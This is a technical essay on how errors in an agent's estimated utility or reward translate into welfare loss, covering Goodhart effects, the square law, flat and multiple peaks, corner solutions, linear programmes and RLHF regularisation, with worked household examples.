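The simulation drew many true utility functions with log-normal weights and, for each one, several estimates with log-normal errors. It also drew random divisions of the budget, with every possible division equally likely. It then ranked about a thousand of these divisions by true utility and by estimated utility, and averaged the results over all the draws.

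With σ = 1, there was no Goodhart effect on average. Average true utility kept rising with estimated rank (higher ranks are better), from about −50 at rank 200 to about −37 at the highest rank. Individual results varied a lot. Half of the divisions with an estimated rank of 800 had a true rank between about 560 and 860.

With σ = 3, average true utility rose up to an estimated rank of about 950 and then fell sharply over the top 50. Picking the division at the 95th percentile was better than picking the one with the highest estimate. Heitzig and Dima found the effect was stronger with larger errors, more equal true weights and fewer goods.

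These are very large errors. A typical weight is wrong by a factor of 2.7 when σ is 1. When σ is 3, a typical weight is wrong by a factor of 20, and one in twenty is wrong by a factor of more than 350. The simulation showed no Goodhart effect at σ = 1, but the many-goods approximation still gives a budget-equivalent loss of 39% there. The lack of an effect shows only that ranking divisions by such a poor estimate still helped on average.

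If an agent ignores its estimates and spends equally on every good, its divergence from the best shares is about η²/2 when there are many goods. An agent that takes its estimates at face value has a divergence of about σ²/2. Spending equally is therefore better when the errors vary more than the weights themselves (σ > η).

The simulation may understate the problem for a powerful optimiser because the agent could choose only from random divisions, not from all possible ones. With many goods, very few random divisions come near the maximum of V. Heitzig and Dima suggest this may be why the effect was weaker with more goods.

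An agent can also avoid the problem by discounting its estimates. Utility is linear in the weights, so an uncertain agent only needs to maximise utility with each weight set to its expected value. If it knows η and σ, the ratio of the expected weights of two goods is the ratio of their estimates raised to the power η²/(η² + σ²). With η = 1 and σ = 3, that power is 0.1, so a good whose estimate is a thousand times higher than another's gets only twice as much money. With many goods, this lowers the budget-equivalent loss from 99% to 36%, though spending equally on every good would lower it to 39%. Heitzig and Dima expect an agent of this kind to show no Goodhart effect as long as it is right about η and σ, but the effect may return if it misjudges how unreliable its estimates are.

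### From precision to data

If the agent learns the weights from observations, its errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations per weight. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls in proportion to 1/n. Suppose a single observation leaves a standard deviation of 1 in a log weight. With many goods, the rule then gives b ≈ 1/(2γn). When γ is 1, a 1% loss requires 50 observations per weight, and a 0.01% loss requires 5,000. When γ is 0.1, both numbers are ten times higher.

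The precision each weight needs doesn't depend on the number of goods, so estimating a hundred weights takes a hundred times as many observations as estimating one, unless each observation gives information about several weights.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove the same rate for a broad class of smooth decision problems, such as choosing how much stock to order or how to spread an investment. With n data points, errors in the estimated parameters and in the decisions fall like 1/√n, while the loss falls like 1/n because it is roughly quadratic in the parameter errors. They also found that, with enough data, fitting the model by ordinary maximum likelihood and then optimising gave a better distribution of losses than choosing the parameters that would have led to the best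 decisions on past data.

Both results require that the model can represent the true situation. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that when it can't, the loss has a floor that more data cannot remove. The part of the loss above the floor usually shrinks like 1/n. The floor can be lower when the parameters are chosen for the decisions they produce, so the earlier ranking of the two methods reverses when the model is sufficiently wrong.

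The shopping example illustrates such a floor. Suppose γ is 2 but the agent assumes logarithmic utility, and the true weights of two goods are 4 and 1. The household should spend twice as much on the first good as on the second. An agent that has learned the weights perfectly still spends four times as much, which gives a budget-equivalent loss of exactly 10%. More data about the weights would not reduce this loss, because the error is in the assumed shape of U.

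The 1/n rate is also of little use for very small samples. In a second SatisfIA model, the agent learned a utility function over five quantities from a slightly noisy ranking of 20 examples. The unknown part of the function was a polynomial with up to 1,024 coefficients. Heitzig and Dima repeated this 100 times and tested each learned function on 1,000 new states. In about a quarter of the runs, the state with the highest learned utility was among the worst 200, compared with a fifth of the time for a random choice.

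### Learning without curvature

When the objective is linear in the decision, a small error either changes nothing or makes the best choice jump to a different option. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that without further assumptions the average loss falls only at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Cutting the loss to a hundredth would then take ten thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times at a rate of 1/n.

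But the loss can shrink faster if the agent faces many decisions and few of them are close calls. In Hu and colleagues' simplest example, the best choice depends on whether a number x is above or below zero, and x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. An agent that puts the threshold at θ instead of zero chooses wrongly only when x is between zero and θ. These mistakes are rare, and each loses little because x is close to zero, so the average loss is ½θ². Since θ shrinks like 1/√n, the loss falls like 1/n even though no single decision has any curvature.

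In general, the loss falls at a rate of n^(−(1+α)/2), where α describes how quickly close calls become rare. The rate is 1/√n when α is 0 and 1/n when α is 1. The faster rates apply when the agent first estimates the costs accurately and then optimises. In simulations of the simple example, the loss from that method fell approximately like n^(−1.02), compared with about n^(−0.67) when training directly for good decisions.

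Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, derive the corresponding square law. If the true costs vary smoothly from case to case, a prediction error of size ε changes the decision in a fraction of cases proportional to ε, and each change causes a loss proportional to ε, so the average loss is proportional to ε². They tested this on feasible sets shaped like a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, and measured exponents between 1.980 and 2.016. The law held less well as the errors grew. It also concerns only averages, so it is little help to someone facing a single important decision.

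Their formula splits the loss into a part due to systematic bias and a part due to random noise. Only the noise part shrinks with more samples. In a problem of trading electricity with a battery, they used the formula to decide where to collect more samples and reduced the loss by 30.8% compared with spreading the samples evenly.

Similarly, if every observation is equally noisy and concerns one good, the shopping agent can minimize its expected loss by making the number of observations of good j proportional to √(sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)). A good that takes 4% of the budget should get about twice as many observations as one that takes 1%, even though its share is four times as large. To apply this rule, the agent needs a rough estimate of the shares in advance.

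### Curvature added by the designer

A designer can also add curvature to an objective that lacks it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, usually does this by maximising the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the system's behaviour before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the reference policy, multiplied by a constant λ that sets its strength.

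The algebra closely resembles that of the shopping example, with the penalty strength λ in place of γ. The loss, measured on the penalised objective, is exactly λ times the divergence of the trained policy from the best one. For small errors, the loss is approximately the variance of the reward error divided by 2λ.

In earlier analyses, which did not use this curvature, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the target loss. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that it grows only with the inverse once the target is small enough. A target one tenth as large then requires ten times as many samples instead of a hundred. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) achieves the same rate with a simpler method that uses the estimated rewards directly, without confidence bounds, and extends the result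 to a more general model of human preferences.

The advantage disappears when the penalty is weak. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study learning from a fixed data set with a finite number of options. Ignoring factors for the size of the problem and how well the data cover it, the loss falls like 1/(λn) when λ is larger than about 1/√n, and only like 1/√n when λ is smaller. They prove that no method can do better in either case, apart from logarithmic factors. The form of the penalty may matter too. Most fast-rate results concern this penalty or others with similar curvature, and an earlier analysis with the divergence reversed gave only the slower rate, according to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026).

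These results give limited reassurance about welfare because they measure the loss on an objective that includes the penalty, and people don't necessarily benefit from a chatbot that stays close to its earlier behaviour. A strong penalty lets the system learn the best compromise quickly, but that compromise may be far from the outcome with the highest true utility. The results also require data that cover the answers a good policy would give. In Ji and colleagues' bound, the loss grows with the largest ratio, across all answers, of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy.

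### Learning from a misunderstood person

An agent usually has to infer people's values from what they do or say. That requires a model of how their behaviour reflects their values, and any such model will be somewhat wrong. Unlike random noise, this error does not average out with more data.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much such a mistake distorts the inferred reward. They first proved that in any problem with continuous actions, and for any set of observations, a person could behave arbitrarily close to the model and still have a true reward far from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by changing behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely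 in practice.

Their second theorem rules out such constructions by requiring each action's log probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least some constant m. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/m times the divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model. Suppose the parameters are the household's log weights. Combining this bound with the Var(e)/(2γ) rule then gives an expected budget-equivalent loss of at most about KL/(mγ), where KL is now the divergence in behaviour, so a slightly wrong model of the household would cause only a slight loss.

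That step works because the shopping agent faces a known problem. Hong and colleagues do not bound the loss in performance because an agent may later use the inferred reward in a different environment, and some environments amplify small errors in it. Their curvature condition can also fail, and they give a simple navigation problem where it does.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. In a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate and players who were still learning the task. They also recorded 10 real people playing the game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model came closer to the actual behaviour, and they saw no sign that a small mistake in the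 model caused a large one in the reward.

Larger mistakes about people can still do serious harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that assumed the person was nearly rational. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for the reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far away to see. If the learner assumes that the person saw both, it wrongly concludes that the bottom reward cannot be worth much less than the top one.

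## What changes when utility is nearly flat or has several peaks?

The square law requires strong concavity, not just strict concavity. Under the strictly concave utility −x⁴, for example, the loss shrinks more slowly than the square of the error in the objective.

### Flat peaks

Every function in the family U(x) = −|x|^p, where p is at least 2, peaks at zero, and a larger p gives a flatter top. Suppose the agent overrates each unit of x by a small amount ε, so that V(x) = −|x|^p + εx.

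1. V peaks where its slope is zero, which means that px^(p−1) = ε.
2. The agent therefore stops at x̂ = (ε/p)^(1/(p−1)).
3. The loss is x̂^p, which equals (ε/p)^(p/(p−1)).

When p is 2, the exponent p/(p−1) is 2 and the loss is ε²/4, which matches the square law for a curvature of 2. When p is 4, the exponent is only 4/3. For very flat peaks, the exponent is close to 1, so the loss is almost proportional to the error.

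| p | Exponent | Drift when ε = 0.01 | Loss when ε = 0.01 | Loss when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.14 | 0.00034 | 0.0073 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.00046 | 0.0060 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.000091 | 0.00093 |

The exponent changes because the agent drifts farther from a flat peak. It moves away from the true peak until the slope of U is steep enough to cancel the error in V. Near a flat peak, U stays almost level for a long way, so even a slight error carries the agent far. With ε = 0.01, it goes 27 times as far under −x⁴ as under −x². The loss is about 14 times as large, because the extra distance outweighs the smaller harm that a given displacement does near a flat peak.

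A flatter peak does not always mean a larger loss. With ε = 0.1, the agent loses less when p is 100 than when p is 2, because U barely falls until x is close to 1. Flatness mainly reduces the benefit of greater precision. The loss for p = 100 is nearly four times the loss for p = 2 when ε = 0.01, and about 36 times when ε = 0.001. To cut the loss to a hundredth, a designer must make the slope error 10 times smaller when p is 2, 32 times smaller when p is 4 and 95 times smaller when p is 100. If errors shrink like 1/√n with n observations, that takes 100 times as much data for p = 2 and 1,000 times as much for p = 4.

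Doikov and Nesterov (2019), in *Minimizing Uniformly Convex Functions by Cubic Regularization of Newton Method*, prove a general bound with the same exponent. They study minimisation, so their signs are reversed here. Their condition replaces the parabola in the definition of strong concavity with a flatter curve: U must fall short of what its slope predicts by at least (σ/p)D^p at distance D, for some positive constant σ. The earlier proof then works with one change. The loss is at most εD − (σ/p)D^p, which is largest when D = (ε/σ)^(1/(p−1)), and so

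loss ≤ ((p−1)/p) · σ^(−1/(p−1)) · ε^(p/(p−1)).

Setting p = 2 and σ = μ recovers the bound ε²/(2μ). For −x⁴, the constants in this result give an upper bound of 0.75ε^(4/3), nearly five times the loss in the example above.

The same drift matters in machine learning. In *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization*, Vary, Martínez-Rubio and Rebeschini (2024) study how much a learned model changes if someone replaces one of its n training examples. The replacement changes the slope of the training objective by an amount proportional to 1/n. To keep the model stable, they add a penalty that satisfies Doikov and Nesterov's condition. For a penalty of fixed strength, their upper bound on the model's change shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(p−1)). Eight times as much data cuts this bound to an eighth when p is 2, but only to a half when p is 4.

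A completely flat top is less of a problem than a nearly flat one. Suppose the household is equally comfortable at any temperature from 19 to 21 degrees, and its utility falls with the square of the distance outside that range. An agent that slightly overrates warmth sets the temperature ε/2 degrees above the range. The loss is ε²/4, the same as for −x². The agent may also move the temperature by up to two degrees within the range, but that doesn't reduce utility.

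### A bound that needs no curvature

As noted earlier, the uniform error, δ, limits the loss to 2δ whatever the shape of U. In symbols,

U(x̂) ≥ V(x̂) − δ ≥ V(x∗) − δ ≥ U(x∗) − 2δ.

The middle step holds because x̂ maximises V. The proof doesn't use slopes or even continuity, so the bound holds however many peaks U has, even when the choice is from a list of separate options.

Perrier (2026) derives this bound in *Post-AGI Economies*, a study of when competitive markets still lead to efficient outcomes if AI systems choose on people's behalf. In the derivation, a person's AI delegate shops with an objective learned from noisy feedback. Perrier notes that concavity "is not required for this bound", and that strict concavity only ensures a single best basket. The bound does require that both objectives reach a maximum within the budget, that the difference between them is bounded, and that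 they share a common scale.

Perrier's proof also gives a sharper result. Write e(x) = V(x) − U(x) for the amount by which V overrates an outcome. Then

loss ≤ e(x̂) − e(x∗) ≤ 2δ.

Only the difference between the errors at two outcomes matters. If the agent overrates every basket by 5, δ is 5 but the loss is zero, so it makes sense to remove any constant error from V before measuring δ. The smallest possible δ is then half the gap between the highest and lowest values of e.

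*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves the same bound for agents that choose a whole course of action over time. If the agent's estimate of the value of every course of action is within δ of the truth, it loses at most 2δ. If instead its estimate of the utility of each time step is within δ, it loses at most 2δ/(1 − β) in total, where β is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before.

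Tětek and colleagues also show that the bound is the best possible without further assumptions. In their example, one action is worth 1 and the other 1 − 2δ, but the agent values both at 1 − δ, so each estimate is off by δ. Because the agent values the actions equally, it may take the worse one and lose the full 2δ.

Random errors can produce losses of a similar size. In another of their examples, the same two actions are worth 1 and 1 − 2δ, and the agent is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by δ (except that no estimate can exceed 1). With probability one quarter, it underrates the better action and overrates the worse one, so the two look equal. If it always breaks this tie by picking the worse action, its average loss is δ/2 per step, a quarter of the worst case.

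When U is curved, either bound can be tighter. For the tilted objective in the first table, 2δ is 0.2 and the square law gives 0.0025. For the rippled objective, 2δ is 0.002 and the square law gives 0.06. A designer who knows both kinds of error can use whichever bound is smaller.

### Two peaks

Now suppose the agent is choosing where along a road the household will live. The best place is next to the workplace, where utility is 1.00. A village ten miles to the east is almost as good, at 0.98. The places in between have neither the short commute nor the quiet of the village, and most of them have a utility of 0. If x is the distance in miles east of the workplace, U(x) is the larger of 1 − ½x² and 0.98 − ½(x − 10)², or 0 where both are negative.

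The agent overrates the surroundings by 0.003 for each mile further east, so V(x) = U(x) + 0.003x. This error raises the village's value by 0.03 to 1.01, while the workplace stays at 1.00. The agent chooses the village, and the household loses 0.02 in utility.

The next table shows what happens with other slope errors.

| Error per mile | Home chosen, in miles east | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
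| 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.000002 |
| 0.0021 | 10.0021 | 0.02 |
| 0.003 | 10.003 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 10.03 | 0.02 |

When the error is below 0.002 per mile, the agent stays on the right peak, so the household loses almost nothing and the square law holds. At 0.002, the error over ten miles equals the difference in height between the two peaks, so they tie in the agent's objective. Just above 0.002, the agent moves to the second peak, and the loss is about ten thousand times larger than just below. The loss then hardly changes, even when the error is ten times as large, because the agent stays near the top of that peak.

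The direction of the error also matters. If the agent underrated the east by 0.003 per mile, it would stay within a few yards of the workplace, and the household would lose less than 0.00001.

### Gradient error times distance

In general, the loss without curvature can be as large as the gradient error times the distance between the two outcomes. Let D be the distance between x∗ and x̂, and suppose that the agent could in principle choose any point on the straight line between them. If V's slope is never off by more than ε along this line, then e can change by at most εD from one end to the other. Perrier's inequality then gives

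loss ≤ εD.

In the village example, the household can lose at most 0.003 × 10, or 0.03. It actually loses 0.02, because the village is only 0.02 worse. If the village had been worth 0.971, the agent would still have chosen it, since 0.971 + 0.03 is more than 1, and the household would have lost 0.029. When the agent moves to a rival peak, the loss is the difference in height between the two peaks. The farther away the rival peak is, the lower it can be and still be chosen.

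The same rule explains the exponents found earlier. Strong concavity keeps D below ε/μ, so the loss contains one factor of ε from the slope and another from the distance. Near a flat peak, D shrinks only like ε^(1/(p−1)), and multiplying that by ε gives the exponent p/(p−1). With a rival peak, the distance is fixed, so reducing ε doesn't shrink D until the agent switches back, and the loss contains only the factor of ε from the slope.

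Strict concavity lies between these cases. If the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, D shrinks to zero as ε does, so the loss shrinks faster than in proportion to ε, but strict concavity doesn't guarantee how much faster. For example, −exp(−1/x²), defined as 0 at x = 0, is strictly concave near zero but flatter there than any power of x. As ε shrinks, its loss eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of ε^1.01.

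Without concavity, the designer also needs to know more about V. When U is strongly concave, the proof of the square law uses the slope error only at x̂, where the agent ends up. The rule for rival peaks requires the slope error to stay small across the whole valley, including at points that would not be chosen under either U or V. A designer who checks V only near the two good locations could find both slopes nearly right and still miss a large error in the difference between V's values at those locations.

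A possible second peak can greatly increase the precision required. Suppose the household will accept a loss of at most 0.0001. If there were only one peak, with a curvature of 1, a slope error of 0.014 would be small enough. If there may be another peak ten miles away, the error has to be below 0.00001 to guarantee that the loss stays within the limit, which is about 1,400 times as strict.

This worst case occurs only when a rival peak is nearly as high as the best one. When such near-ties are rare, the average loss is again proportional to the square of the error, as it was for linear objectives. Suppose that, over many decisions, the height difference between the peaks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An error that raises the rival's relative height by 0.03 changes the choice in only 3% of these decisions, and the average loss when it does is 0.015. The average loss over all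 decisions is therefore 0.00045, or ½(εD)².

### Jumps in behaviour

Two agents with errors of 0.0019 and 0.0021 per mile have almost the same objective but place the household at locations ten miles apart. Someone who watched only the first agent would have little reason to expect the second agent's choice.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version of this contrast for reinforcement learning, with language models as the main application. If the reward for every action changes by at most δ, the best achievable total value changes by at most δ/(1 − β). But when two or more actions tie for best in some situation, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the agent switch between them. If the best action is unique in every situation, and stays unique under all small changes in reward, the agent's behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

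Xu's proof starts from the agent's total values and adds a small bump to the value of one of the tied actions, making it the only best one. It then works backwards to a reward function that would produce these new values. The new rewards differ from the old ones by less than twice the height of the bump. The switch itself loses no value under the original reward, because the new action was already one of the best.

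Choosing at random among tied actions does not remove the jump. With two tied actions, the agent takes each half the time, but any slight advantage for one makes the agent choose it every time.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) has a simpler example, with a reward of cx. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if it is negative. Changing c slightly changes the best behaviour only if c is close to zero. The best behaviour therefore jumps only at a few boundaries, and the agent's options are nearly equal in value there.

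A designer can smooth out these jumps by rewarding the agent for some randomness. Xu proves that this method, entropy regularisation, makes behaviour change gradually with the reward, though the agent gives up some reward in return. Suppose the household's agent considers only the two best locations and gets a bonus of 0.01 times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it divides its chances between them. With a perfectly accurate V, it now picks the village about 12% of the time and loses 0.0024 on average, whereas without the bonus it would lose nothing. When the error is 0.003 per mile, it picks the village 73% of the time and loses 0.015 on average, instead of 0.02.

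Xu considers jumps important for language models because people use the text itself, so a change in behaviour matters even if the score barely moves. This is a good reason to distrust an incomplete reward. But if U includes everything people care about, two answers with the same utility are equally good for them, and a jump between them does no harm.

### How a first-order loss becomes a large one

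Without concavity, the possible loss becomes first-order and the agent's behaviour can jump. Neither effect by itself produces a catastrophe as long as the uniform error δ is small. Even if the agent moves the household to a completely different place, the household loses at most 2δ. If δ is 1% of the range of U, the loss is at most 2% of that range.

A small gradient error doesn't give the same protection, because it can add up over a long distance. Suppose the road also reaches a third place, 500 miles east, where the household would be miserable and utility is 0. The agent still overrates each mile by only 0.003, but over 500 miles this adds up to 1.5. V is therefore 1.5 there, compared with 1.01 in the village, so the agent picks the worst place on the road. The household loses 1, the most it can lose on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient error has not changed, but the uniform error is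 now at least 0.75, whatever constant is subtracted from V.

This matters for an agent that gains options as it becomes more capable. On the short road, the error of 0.003 per mile reduced welfare by only 0.02. On the longer road, the same error could favour a much worse outcome, even though the agent's objective had not become any worse.

Strong concavity would help here, but less than the square law first suggests. With a curvature of 1 everywhere, a place 500 miles from the peak would have to be at least 125,000 units of utility worse, and an error of 1.5 could never make up that difference. But utility on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot curve that strongly over such a long road. On a road of length R, some place is at least R/2 from the peak, and with curvature μ, utility there must be at least μR²/8 lower. So μ cannot exceed 8/R², and the square-law bound is at least (εR)²/16. For a 500-mile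 road, that is 0.14, which is much better than losing everything but far more than the 0.0000045 that a curvature of 1 would give.

So whether or not U is concave, a designer has to ask how large the error can be for any of the agent's options. Counting disagreements, as Cross and colleagues do, does not keep that error small, because V can still be badly wrong about a few outcomes. The 2δ bound then puts no useful limit on the welfare loss.

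## What happens at corner solutions?

The derivation of the square law started from an interior optimum. At a corner solution, U may still be rising towards the limit, in which case a small step away from the corner lowers U in proportion to the step rather than its square, and the square law seems to fail. Whether it does depends on whether the agent is wrong about marginal values, the ranking of options that have no diminishing returns, or the position of the limit.

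### A limit with slack to spare

Suppose the household could hire a gardener for x hours a week, but its money would do more good elsewhere. Hiring lowers utility at a rate of λ per hour at first, and this rate rises by μ with each further hour. Relative to hiring nobody,

U(x) = −λx − ½μx², for x ≥ 0.

The best choice is x = 0, and an hour of gardening would have to be worth λ more before hiring made sense. Now suppose the agent overrates each hour by ε, so that V(x) = U(x) + εx.

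1. The slope of V is ε − λ − μx.
2. If ε is at most λ, V never rises as x increases. The agent hires nobody, and the loss is zero.
3. If ε is greater than λ, V peaks at x̂ = (ε − λ)/μ.
4. The loss is then λx̂ + ½μx̂², which simplifies to (ε² − λ²)/(2μ).

The table uses λ = μ = 1 and compares the loss with the earlier bound, ε²/(2μ).

| Error ε | Hours hired | Welfare loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
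| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.605 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |

The loss rises steeply once the error passes the threshold. At an interior optimum with the same curvature, an error of 0.01 loses 0.00005. Here, the first 0.01 beyond the threshold loses about 200 times as much, because the slope of U at the corner is already 1. But above the threshold, the loss is always λ²/(2μ) below the bound, or 0.5 in this example, so the corner makes the specification more tolerant of error. An agent that underrates gardening loses nothing, however large the error, because it still hires nobody.

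The proof of the bound did not assume an interior solution, so it also covers corners. The bound is tighter when the corner has slack, meaning that U falls at a rate of at least λ > 0 in every feasible direction from x∗. The loss at distance D is then at least λD + ½μD², and the proof showed that it is at most εD − ½μD². If ε exceeds λ, it follows that D ≤ (ε − λ)/μ and the loss is at most (ε² − λ²)/(2μ). Otherwise the loss is zero.

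Corner solutions usually have slack in only some directions. The household may be far from hiring a gardener but still be balancing food against fuel at the margin, and the ordinary square law applies to that choice.

Production planning has the same kind of slack. LINDO Systems' *Analyzing Solutions*, a guide to the results of optimisation software, describes a factory whose best plan includes two products but no video recorders. A recorder has a "reduced cost" of $3, meaning that the resources it would use are worth $3 more than the profit it would bring. A planner who overestimates that profit by $2 therefore still makes no recorders and loses nothing.

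In all these examples the true optimum is at the corner. An agent can also end up at a corner by giving a good no weight. This fits the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark, reported in *Edge instantiation*, that maximisation tends to set unconstrained aspects of a solution to extreme values.

### Linear utility

The gardener's hours had diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the household is choosing between two fuels that heat the house equally well, and that each pound spent is worth 1.00 on the first fuel and 0.95 on the second, no matter how much the household buys. Utility is linear, so the household should spend its whole fuel budget on the first.

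The agent underrates the better fuel and overrates the worse one by the same percentage. With errors of 2%, it values them at 0.980 and 0.969 and buys only the better fuel, so the household loses nothing. With errors of 3%, it values them at 0.970 and 0.979 and buys only the worse fuel, so the household loses 5% of its fuel budget. The switch happens at an error of about 2.6%. Larger errors do no further harm, because there is no third fuel to switch to.

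Even slight curvature changes this pattern. The next table gives the budget-equivalent loss for linear utility and for a curvature parameter of 0.1, with the same weights of 1.00 and 0.95.

| Error in each weight | Loss with linear utility | Loss with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 0% | 0.20% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.1% |

When γ is 0.1, the best basket contains both fuels, with about 63% of the money spent on the better one. Every error shifts the split a little, so even a 1% error reduces welfare. But spending doesn't switch suddenly from one fuel to the other, and the loss from a 3% error is less than a tenth of the loss under linear utility.

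With many fuels to choose from, the loss under linear utility could exceed 5%. If each weight may be off by a fraction e in either direction, the agent could choose a fuel worth as little as (1 − e)/(1 + e) times the best one, a worst-case loss of 2e/(1 + e). This is 5.8% for errors of 3% and 2.0% for errors of 1%. A designer who doesn't know how close the competing fuels are in value has to plan for a loss roughly proportional to the error. Hu and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, in which the average loss is at most a constant times the average error in the weights.

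### Linear programmes

The choice between fuels is a very small linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear limits. Its feasible set is a shape with flat sides, called a polytope if it is bounded. A linear objective always reaches its maximum over a polytope at a vertex, or corner point, though other points may tie. Research on predicting the weights in such problems relies on this property. For example, *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (2026) assumes that the decision is always a vertex and measures the loss as the difference in objective value between the chosen vertex and the best one.

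Amaldi's *Foundations of Operations Research* gives an example with two products. The aim is to maximise x₁ + x₂ while keeping ½x₁ + x₂ at or below 2 and 2x₁ + x₂ at or below 4, with neither amount negative. The best plan is to make 4/3 of each product, for a total value of 8/3. This plan remains the best for any weight on the first product between ½ and 2, so a planner can halve or double the true weight of 1 and lose nothing. If the planner sets the weight at 2.1, the best plan by that objective is to make two units of the first product and none of the second. The true value of that plan is only 2, a quarter less than the maximum.

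Ranges like these can mislead when several weights are wrong at once. In an example from the University of Lisbon's *Applied Operations Research*, a pulp mill's objective weights each kind of pulp by the water pollution it causes, at 1 for mechanical pulp and 1.5 for chemical pulp. The plan stays the same if the mechanical weight is between 0.75 and 1.5, or if the chemical weight is between 1 and 2, as long as the other weight is correct. Both ranges follow from one condition, that mechanical pulp pollutes at least half as much as chemical pulp but no more than it. Estimates of 1.3 for mechanical pulp and 1.2 for chemical pulp are each within range, but together they make mechanical pulp the more polluting of the two, which breaks the condition and changes the plan.

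The square law can still hold on average, and Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues say this is also true of problems that require whole-number answers. For example, suppose an agent chooses a point in a regular hexagon whose vertices are at distance 1 from the centre. The true objective points in a random direction, and the agent's objective is off by 10 degrees. Five times out of six, the agent still picks the right vertex and loses nothing. Otherwise it picks a neighbouring vertex and loses 0.087 on average, and at most 0.17. The average loss over all directions is therefore 0.0145.

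On a disc of radius 1, the same error would cause a loss of 0.0152 every time, by the formula from Gancarova's example. The disc has no vertices, and its curved edge has the same effect that a curved utility function has elsewhere. The average loss on the hexagon is almost the same, but all of it comes from one decision in six.

### Rewards that count visits

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, often has this linear structure too. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action, so it is linear in the frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a polytope whose vertices correspond to behaviour with no random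 choices, so finding the best behaviour is a linear programme.

A reward of this kind has no diminishing returns, so apart from discounting, the thousandth visit to a state adds as much as the first. As the angle between the proxy and the true reward grows, the behaviour that maximises the proxy stays at the same vertex until the angle passes a critical value, then "snaps to a different endpoint".

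During training the agent approaches its final vertex gradually, and this can produce a Goodhart effect. Karwowski and colleagues consider an agent that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the polytope, the true reward also rises at first. When the agent reaches a side of the polytope, it must turn to follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In simulations of grid worlds and other small environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how they made the proxies, by blending the true reward with a second random one.

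They also worked out when the agent should stop. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, a step can't lower the true reward as long as the proxy gains at least sin θ times its own magnitude per unit of distance. As with the gardener's slack condition, an error of limited size can't reverse a large enough difference in value. For an angle of 10 degrees, the agent should stop once the proxy's rate of gain drops to about 17% of the highest possible rate.

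In the simulations, this rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the true reward would keep rising. It also needs a correct limit on the angle, because if the true angle is larger than θ, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops early.

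### Errors in the limit itself

So far the agent has known which options are feasible and misjudged only their value, but it could also be wrong about the limit. The welfare lost from that mistake depends on the limit's shadow price, the rate at which the best attainable welfare rises as the limit loosens. Amaldi defines it as the most a company would pay for one more unit of a resource.

In Amaldi's example, raising the first limit from 2 to 3 changes the best plan to 2/3 of the first product and 8/3 of the second. The total value rises from 8/3 to 10/3, so the shadow price is 2/3. A planner who believes the limit is 1.9 instead of 2 leaves a tenth of a unit unused and loses 0.067. If the planner believes it is 1.99, the loss is 0.0067. Reducing the error tenfold reduces the loss only tenfold, whereas under the square law the loss would fall a hundredfold.

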